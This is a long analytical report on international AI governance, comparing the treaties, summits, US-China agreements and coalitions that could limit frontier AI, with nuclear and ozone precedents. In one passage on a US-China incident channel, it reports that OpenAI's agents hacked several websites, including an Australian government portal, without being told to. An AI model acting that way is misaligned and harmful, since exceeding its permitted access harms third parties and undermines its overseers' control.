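The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Non-European countries can join too, and Japan and Canada have signed. Governments that ratify the convention must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

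The convention binds governments, which can either apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with the companies in some other way. It does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security. A company in a country that has ratified the convention could therefore train a dangerous model without breaking any of the convention's rules, unless that country has a stricter law of its own.

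### What is WAICO for?

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but WAICO had not yet settled its leadership or governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

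The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa but no EU country, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the conference where China launched the organisation, so most of those who attended did not sign.

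Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, a common name for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, but also said that a handful of countries could not govern AI.

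A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI institutions and texts. They scored how much weight each gives to several principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI law −2 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. The UN panel and Dialogue scored 0. None of the eight Western-led bodies got the top mark for helping poorer countries develop AI, and six got zero. WAICO was also unusual in being open to any state without a test of the state's values. Only the Chinese initiative that preceded it also combined this openness with a clear emphasis on development and sovereignty.

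The index is slightly lopsided because three of its five principles count as positive and only two as negative, so an institution that gave full weight to all five would score +1. WAICO's scores also come from its founders' promises, while several of the Western scores come from negotiated law. But the finding that WAICO fills a gap seems right, because Western governments have mostly written rules about the risks of a technology that many other countries have barely been able to use.

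Guey and colleagues also scored each case out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one. It would score higher now because it has members and a signed agreement, but a government deciding whether to join still cannot tell how much say it would have.

### What did the Bridgetown summit ask for?

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His joint call with Mottley was more cautious. In it, they asked states to begin discussions on such a framework, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks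 On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. In HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he describes it as a structure in which countries could build their own safety systems. This makes the framework easier for governments to accept but leaves open how an independent evaluator would get access to a model if the developer refused.

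The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that either government had promised anything. The hosts wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries develop AI capacity, but their declaration named no donors. Participants proposed that countries in the same region share AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

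Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to deliver the framework he wants within a year. The UN agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel, then took about 11 months to adopt a resolution creating it and another six to appoint its members. A general text within a year is therefore possible, but working oversight would take longer.

Two months before Bridgetown, Norway and Finland published a more demanding proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models, and for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first, and 32 countries had signed by November.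 The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, and the text does not specify those levels of capability, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

### Where do governments stand?

| Text | United States | China | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
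| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | No | Signed | No | No |
| Norway–Finland call, first signatories, September 2026 | No | No | Commission signed | No |

The United States opposes giving an international body authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control. It prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies. In September 2026 Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

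**China** says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) make a case for this in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China. They argue that no country can contain the risks of AI alone and that export controls reflect a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. A UN-centred system would suit China because developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and many share its interest in wider access to the technology. But China has not signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, which would begin work on the kind of verification that could cover Chinese laboratories.

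The **EU** has gone furthest in passing binding rules and also tends to sign texts drafted by others. **India** signs broad declarations, but it stayed out of the Chinese-led organisation, the European convention and the first round of the Norwegian and Finnish call. This fits its wider practice of working with rival powers without joining a bloc.

**Smaller states** mostly want a say over a technology that others build. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the Norwegian and Finnish call because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At Bridgetown, Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados cannot regulate a company in California, but it can set terms for what it buys, and Mottley said her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency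 as a condition of buying it.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call at the start. They evidently do not see the two as rival camps, which is some evidence against a Great Fracture in AI governance.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. That year the United States also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI systems, and China sponsored one on helping other countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

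In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement about AI by the two countries' leaders. It was an easy promise, because neither military is likely to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It also did not cover AI systems that might warn a president of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a mistake by one of those could matter just as much.

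Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026, when they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and says both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

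The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Yet Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, because it was so far ahead, he did not want to open up its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, without being told to. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid in the same way, China might take it for a deliberate attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in the same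 article what would count as an incident and who would be the contact on each side.

A direct line between governments helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI in two different ways in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes, then that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would require a human to be involved even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would let the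 drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account was vaguer than either. Xinhua said that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Checking compliance would be very hard, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, and an observer could not tell which had happened.

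The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, which he worried might be "too super". This was a real change of tone, but he gave no details or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

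These agreements mainly help states manage accidents, and none slows the AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump feels free to hold talks because Trump believes the United States is ahead, but that belief also gives Trump little reason to accept limits.

### Are there any rules for military AI?

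Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat, a publication that covers Geneva diplomacy, reported that experts have two years to draft the rules and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

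The talks work by consensus, so any participant can block an agreement. If 120 countries took part and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, they would all agree only about 30 per cent of the time. In practice, the objections come from a few military powers, the states whose weapons matter most.

The General Assembly can vote instead, though its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee and five opposed it, including the United States. The states in the majority could write their own treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, but the main producers of these autonomous weapons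 would probably not join.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on responsible military use of AI, which covers intelligence and logistics as well as weapons. The United States and China endorsed the general call to action from the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Unlike the civilian summits, which gained signatures as their texts became broader, these meetings lost signatures as the promises became more specific.

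### Does it hurt to have so many bodies?

In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared governing AI through one central institution with governing it through many. They argued that a central body would have more political weight and avoid duplication. Small countries could follow one set of talks instead of dozens, and governments could not choose the forum with the weakest rules. But a central body would be slow to create and hard to change as the technology changed. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many do. In Guey and colleagues' summary, the three concluded that fragmentation has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing bodies can experiment and adapt.

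Poorer countries are clearly at a disadvantage. A 2025 study by Johannes Geith and colleagues, which Guey and colleagues build on, coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found that they were concentrated in Europe and that many did similar things. Few small governments can afford to send experts to all of them. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. Gill cites World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

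Governments also choose the forums that suit them. The United States voted against the UN panel but agreed to a private channel with China. China helped found a new organisation in which it is by far the strongest member. Guey and colleagues call this *competitive regime creation*, in which states that dislike the existing institutions build new ones to challenge them.

The variety of bodies has done little direct harm to safety so far, because hardly any of them have binding rules that could conflict. It has also allowed some work that a universal body might have blocked. The institutes could run joint tests without waiting for China, and the EU could pass a law without American consent.

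Fragmentation would become more harmful if governments started reporting serious incidents. One laboratory's near miss might be reported to the EU, another's to WAICO and a third's through the channel between Washington and Beijing, and nobody would see that all three had the same cause. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes Guterres's plan for common terms and comparable tests, which would help without requiring a central authority.

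In a review of a book by Maas, Chesterman doubts that the design of institutions is the main problem. Maas argues that governments can do a good deal with a fragmented system, but Chesterman objects that the book doesn't explain who will act. He sees governments and companies as having different kinds of power and little reason to use them for a common purpose. He also thinks that major changes to international institutions usually need a crisis, such as the Second World War, which led to the creation of the UN. He allows for exceptions such as the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, but the scientific consensus was clearer in that case than it is on AI.

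Chesterman is right that power matters more here. Merging all these bodies would not make the United States or China willing to let inspectors into a data centre. It would probably save small countries time and money, which is a good reason to merge some of them, but it would do little about the race to build the most advanced AI.

### Which of these constrain a frontier developer?

Declarations such as those from Bletchley and New Delhi place no legal duty on companies. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that most international commitments on AI are of this kind. Such commitments can still influence the laws governments later pass.

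Voluntary commitments are more specific because companies put their own names to them. The 16 companies' promise in Seoul not to release models with unacceptable risks would seriously constrain them if they kept it, but each company decides which risks are unacceptable and faces no penalty for changing its mind. Several missed the deadline for publishing their plans. In 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered signatures from 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders for a Paris Call for AI Security. He said companies should have to agree to its principles before selling in a market, which would make the voluntary text nearly compulsory.

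American AI companies have to comply with the EU's AI Act if they want European customers, even though the US government has accepted no such rules. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or order it to withdraw a model.

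China also has binding rules, including safety assessments for public AI services and labels on AI-generated content. These rules apply to services in China and don't reassure foreign governments, which have no way to check how officials enforce them.

Some critics think better enforcement of existing laws would achieve more than a new agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to use their laws against computer attacks and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would be quicker than a treaty and could deter companies from being careless, but it would not settle the rivalry between governments. Neither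 the United States nor China is likely to punish its own companies for moving too fast if it thinks the other will not.

The EU's law also has a gap where the AI race is most intense. Its duties depend on a company offering a model in Europe, and it exempts military uses. A developer could use its strongest model inside its own laboratory in the United States or China to build the next one, and have few or no duties under the law until it offered a model in Europe.

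## What could work without strong universal institutions?

Limits on frontier AI could come from arrangements outside the UN. The great powers could consult one another as they did in nineteenth-century Europe, or the United States and China could make a deal and press other countries to follow it. Smaller clubs and coalitions of middle powers could write rules of their own. One country could also get so far ahead that it set the rules alone. Governments tried several of these approaches with nuclear weapons, and that record shows where they tend to fail.

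### Could six powers run a new concert?

*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) proposed a permanent steering group of China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The six account for roughly two-thirds of the world's wealth and military spending, according to the New Statesman (2021). Each would send senior diplomats to a headquarters somewhere like Geneva or Singapore, where they would seek consensus without formal votes.

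In a shorter piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, which Haass then ran, they explain why existing bodies are inadequate. G7 and G20 leaders meet briefly and argue over communiqués, vetoes paralyse the Security Council, and America's alliances are clubs of democracies.

Their precedent is the Concert of Europe, which worked while its members were willing to restrain one another. These six seem to show little of that willingness. Russia invaded Ukraine eleven months after the essay appeared, and the EU has since helped to arm Ukraine. China has serious disputes with India, Japan and the United States.

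Stewart Patrick, who worked under Haass, called the proposal seductive but unpersuasive. Alexandroff and Bradford, in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, accept that China is now in many ways America's peer but, as their title suggests, see no need for a new body. All six proposed members already belong to the G20. Kupchan now favours a network of high-level coordinating councils, according to Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*

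For AI, the six would include the United States and China, which build the strongest models, and, through the EU, the Netherlands, where ASML is based. They would leave out South Korea, whose companies make most of the advanced memory in AI chips, and Taiwan, which China would not accept as a member. It would be useful for a concert to agree on what to avoid in a crisis, such as attacks on data centres, because Russia and India have nuclear weapons and could misread an AI incident as easily as China could. But the concert would have no inspectors, so it could not show that anyone was keeping to a limit on training.

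### How did two rivals limit their own weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited the weapons they could count. In 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and agreed not to hide them or interfere with each other's satellites. Because satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, the agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides kept adding more.

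By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to let in each other's inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. One Soviet factory still made a permitted missile with a first stage that looked much like a banned missile's, so American inspectors watched the factory gates around the clock and could X-ray large containers leaving the site.

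*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check for themselves. Nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a good reason to base an agreement on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, rather than on model behaviour.

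*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that AI inspectors would face many of the same problems as nuclear inspectors. They would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and account for a country's entire stock of equipment that also has civilian uses. It judged that governments would accept less inspection for AI because they took its risks less seriously, but that this could change.

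The two superpowers could make these deals without a universal institution because they were limiting only their own weapons. Keeping other countries from building nuclear weapons was much harder.

### Why did other countries join the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The Soviet Union most feared a West German bomb. The United States had wanted to include West Germany in a shared NATO nuclear force, and serious talks with Moscow became possible only after that plan faded in 1965.

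American and Soviet diplomats then worked out a text in private and presented identical drafts in August 1967. The drafts left the inspection rules blank and had no article on disarmament. Western European governments wanted their own nuclear agency to do the inspections, but the Soviet Union distrusted it because all its members belonged to NATO. Settling this took about a year. Mexico, West Germany and others also won changes to the treaty.

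The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a loosely worded promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

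Verdier (2008) shows in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that this offer was worth much more to some countries than to others. The paper models two neighbouring rivals. If only one has the bomb, it gains z in influence and the other loses z. Building the bomb costs c. The superpowers offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction, d, for staying out.

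If its rival builds the bomb, a country that joins gets a − z, while one that stays out and builds a bomb of its own gets −c − d. Joining is therefore at least as good if:

a + d ≥ z − c

The same condition applies if the rival gives up the bomb. So the fiercer the rivalry, the more the superpowers must offer or threaten.

A treaty gives every country the same terms, so terms generous enough to win over the most reluctant countries give the others more than they need. Suppose that out of 100 countries, 70 need a reward worth 1 to join, 25 need 4 and 5 need 20. Winning over all of them would take a reward of 20 for each country, or 2,000 in total. If the treaty instead offers 1, and the superpowers add 3 for each of the 25 in separate deals and leave out the last 5, the total falls to 170.

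The superpowers did roughly this. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had no use for a bomb and joined quickly. Norway could do without one because NATO protected it. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor there and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked worst where rivalry was most intense. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. India worried about China, and Pakistan would not sign without India. Brazil's refusal kept Argentina and Chile out until the 1990s. North Korea joined but later left.

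### Did the superpowers replace a universal institution or build one?

The nuclear nonproliferation regime relied on both consent and pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that nobody could force most countries to give up the right to nuclear weapons, so the rules had to serve those countries' basic interests too. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to work together to coerce a few countries, and could manage this only because most others complied voluntarily. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

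Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that the French and Chinese bombs caused inside each alliance. In a review for the security studies forum ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the superpowers' ability by then to destroy each other. If Nuti is right, rivals may cooperate more easily once neither can hope to win. That is discouraging for AI as long as both sides think they can still win the race.

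The treaty now has 191 members but is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, and Iran has kept inspectors away from nuclear sites that the United States bombed in 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would weaken the cooperation the treaty has always relied on.

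### Could Washington and Beijing do the same for AI?

The most detailed proposal for a two-power bargain comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty run by an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The Council could later add other states with power over AI development, making it something like a concert of powers.

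The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Like the agreement that Barnett describes, the treaty would restrict AI research, and the halt could last for decades.

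Scher and colleagues think the two countries could not do this alone for long. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If both paused, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and would deny chips to those that refused. They could use sanctions, and eventually more forceful means, against a country that still tried to build superintelligence.

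This goes well beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let its founders keep their nuclear weapons. In Verdier's terms, the countries with the most to lose by complying with that treaty were outsiders such as India, and the superpowers could leave them out. With AI, the countries with the most to lose are the United States and China, and a halt without them would be pointless.

For this reason, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Hitler. Germany had attacked both countries, so neither had to persuade the other that the danger was real. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, do not agree that superintelligence is a threat of this kind. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty yet, and suggest starting with exchanges of information and building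 up to the treaty.

The White House is far from this, not least because Trump thinks the United States is ahead by at least a year and possibly two, as CBS News reported in September.

The weaker side might obtain an agreement by threatening war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company is building AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows. The two governments then make a lopsided deal in which China mostly inspects American data centres, and perhaps gets the previous generation of American models. This outcome is more hopeful than sabotage, but it depends on the US government believing the threat and on China not acting on it.

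A closer copy of the nuclear treaty would let the United States and China keep frontier AI while all other countries gave up building it in return for access. The two governments would probably like this much better. But it would not slow the race between them, and other countries would object to second-class status, as Italy did in 1968.

### What can a small club do?

A *minilateral* group is a small set of states, chosen by interest or power, that acts outside universal institutions. The best nuclear precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began in 1975 when seven countries that sold nuclear fuel and technology, including both superpowers, started to coordinate their exports. This gave them leverage over countries that wanted reactors, without needing every country's agreement. The group now has 48 members.

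The United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the supply of machines for making advanced chips, and all three restrict sales to China. A group like this can slow a rival down, but it cannot reassure China, because its members have made China no promises about their own AI.

The Paris Call for AI Security of November 2026 is an attempt to set standards. Governments and AI developers promised to build a common framework for testing models for misuse in cyberattacks and weapons and for loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They will publish non-sensitive results in one public collection. Developers also agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have a way to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for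 large-scale harm.

These promises are more specific than those in most AI declarations, and the companies behind several leading models have signed. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. ABC Color's list of the governments present includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands but not China. Britain hopes to raise AI safety at the G20, which includes China, when it chairs the group in 2027.

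In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the G7 for an international forum that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). A group of democracies could set up such a forum quickly, and its tests would be useful even if China ignored them. It would do much less to slow the AI race, since American companies could fairly say that the strictest rules applied only to them.

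### What can middle powers do?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told leaders at Davos in January 2026 that the rules-based international order was over. In the speech, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), he argued that middle powers should depend less on the great powers and form different coalitions for different problems. He wants Canada to work with other democracies on AI so that it does not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

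In *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026), the German foreign policy analyst Thorsten Benner called the doctrine by far the best account a Western leader had given of how middle powers can cope, but he also thought it needed more realism.

Money is the most obvious problem for a coalition of middle powers. Five American technology companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no such coalition could come close to that. It advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than price. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls anything short of competing at the frontier "sovereignty theatre", though he also says middle powers are not set up to compete there. Brookings' advice seems more practical, but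 a country that follows it will still have no say over how others build the strongest models.

Canada's best precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which it helped launch without the United States, Russia or China. Governments could carry out much of that treaty by destroying their own mines, but a middle power without frontier AI models cannot make frontier AI safer in the same way.

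*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would put economic pressure on the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in agreed steps, up to complete economic isolation, as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could treat that research as an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

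The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU and Japan together have about a fifth of world GDP but only about 7 per cent of the population. India alone could make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would fall slightly short of the population threshold even if Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil all joined.

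Reaching the threshold would be easier than using it. The EU, Japan and South Korea gave way to American tariffs in 2025, when much less was at stake. The Netherlands could in theory stop exporting the machines that make leading chips, but ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could retaliate directly.

Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models is a milder middle-power strategy. The two countries ask UN members to consider a new institution and threaten nobody, so the call is easy to sign. Without the United States and China, though, the institution would have no frontier laboratories to inspect.

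### How did trade help to save the ozone layer?

Using trade to draw in reluctant countries has worked before. In 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every member of the UN now belongs to it.

Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. This gave exporting countries a good reason to join, as South Korea did in 1992.

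Such measures get stronger as a treaty grows. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out, but would lose 25 if every other country belonged and refused to trade with it. If members account for 30 per cent of its trade, it loses only 7.5 and stays out. Once their share passes 40 per cent, it does better to join, and the next country then has more to lose by staying out.

Cheap substitutes for the chemicals lower that threshold. If they reduce the savings from staying out to only 5, the country will join once members account for 20 per cent of its trade. Chemical companies developed replacements, and DuPont, a large American producer, came to support international limits.

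Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer members also set up a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

The ozone treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. An equivalent rule for AI would use countries' share of chips rather than GDP, and no coalition could meet it without the United States. The largest producers of the chemicals also joined the ozone treaty early, whereas the middle-power plan would have to coerce the largest AI producers, which would be outside the coalition.

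AI also has no cheap substitute. Members could offer access to existing models and to specialised systems, such as those used in medicine, but a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would not see these as substitutes. In the example, a country that valued staying out at 30 would refuse to join even if the whole world stopped trading with it. The middle-power proposal acknowledges that economic pressure may fail once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach.

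Cheating on the ozone treaty is also easier to detect than a secret AI training run, which leaves no similar trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed new emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

### Would one dominant power be safer?

Race models suggest that a country far enough ahead could be careful without losing its lead. It could also deny dangerous technology to others. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945. In 1946 it proposed an international agency to control dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto over punishments, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to stop its programme while the Americans still had theirs, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

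Dominance worked better among allies. American protection helped persuade Norway, Japan and South Korea to do without nuclear weapons. France doubted that protection and built its own nuclear weapons.

Something similar may be happening with AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline until July. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. KSAT reported that France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed.

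The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, defends the American lead in AI as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. The argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where better AI can help defenders find flaws first. It is weaker for superintelligence, because a larger expected lead gives China more reason to act before that lead becomes permanent. Also, nobody outside the United States could check that the leader was being careful.

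### Which arrangement would hold up best?

| Arrangement | Includes every state able to build frontier AI? | Can it verify limits? | Would it survive a change of government? | Would excluded states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of six | Yes | No, without inspectors | The meetings might | Some would, if it only held talks |
| US–China bargain | Yes, for now | Partly, if both admit inspectors | Doubtful | Only with benefits or pressure |
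| Minilateral club | No, if China stays out | Only among members | Doubtful without a treaty | China probably would not |
| Middle-power coalition | No | Not in the US or China | Possibly, as a treaty | The US and China would resist |
| One dominant power | Only the leader | It could check others, but they could not check it | Its policy could change overnight | Its main rival would not |

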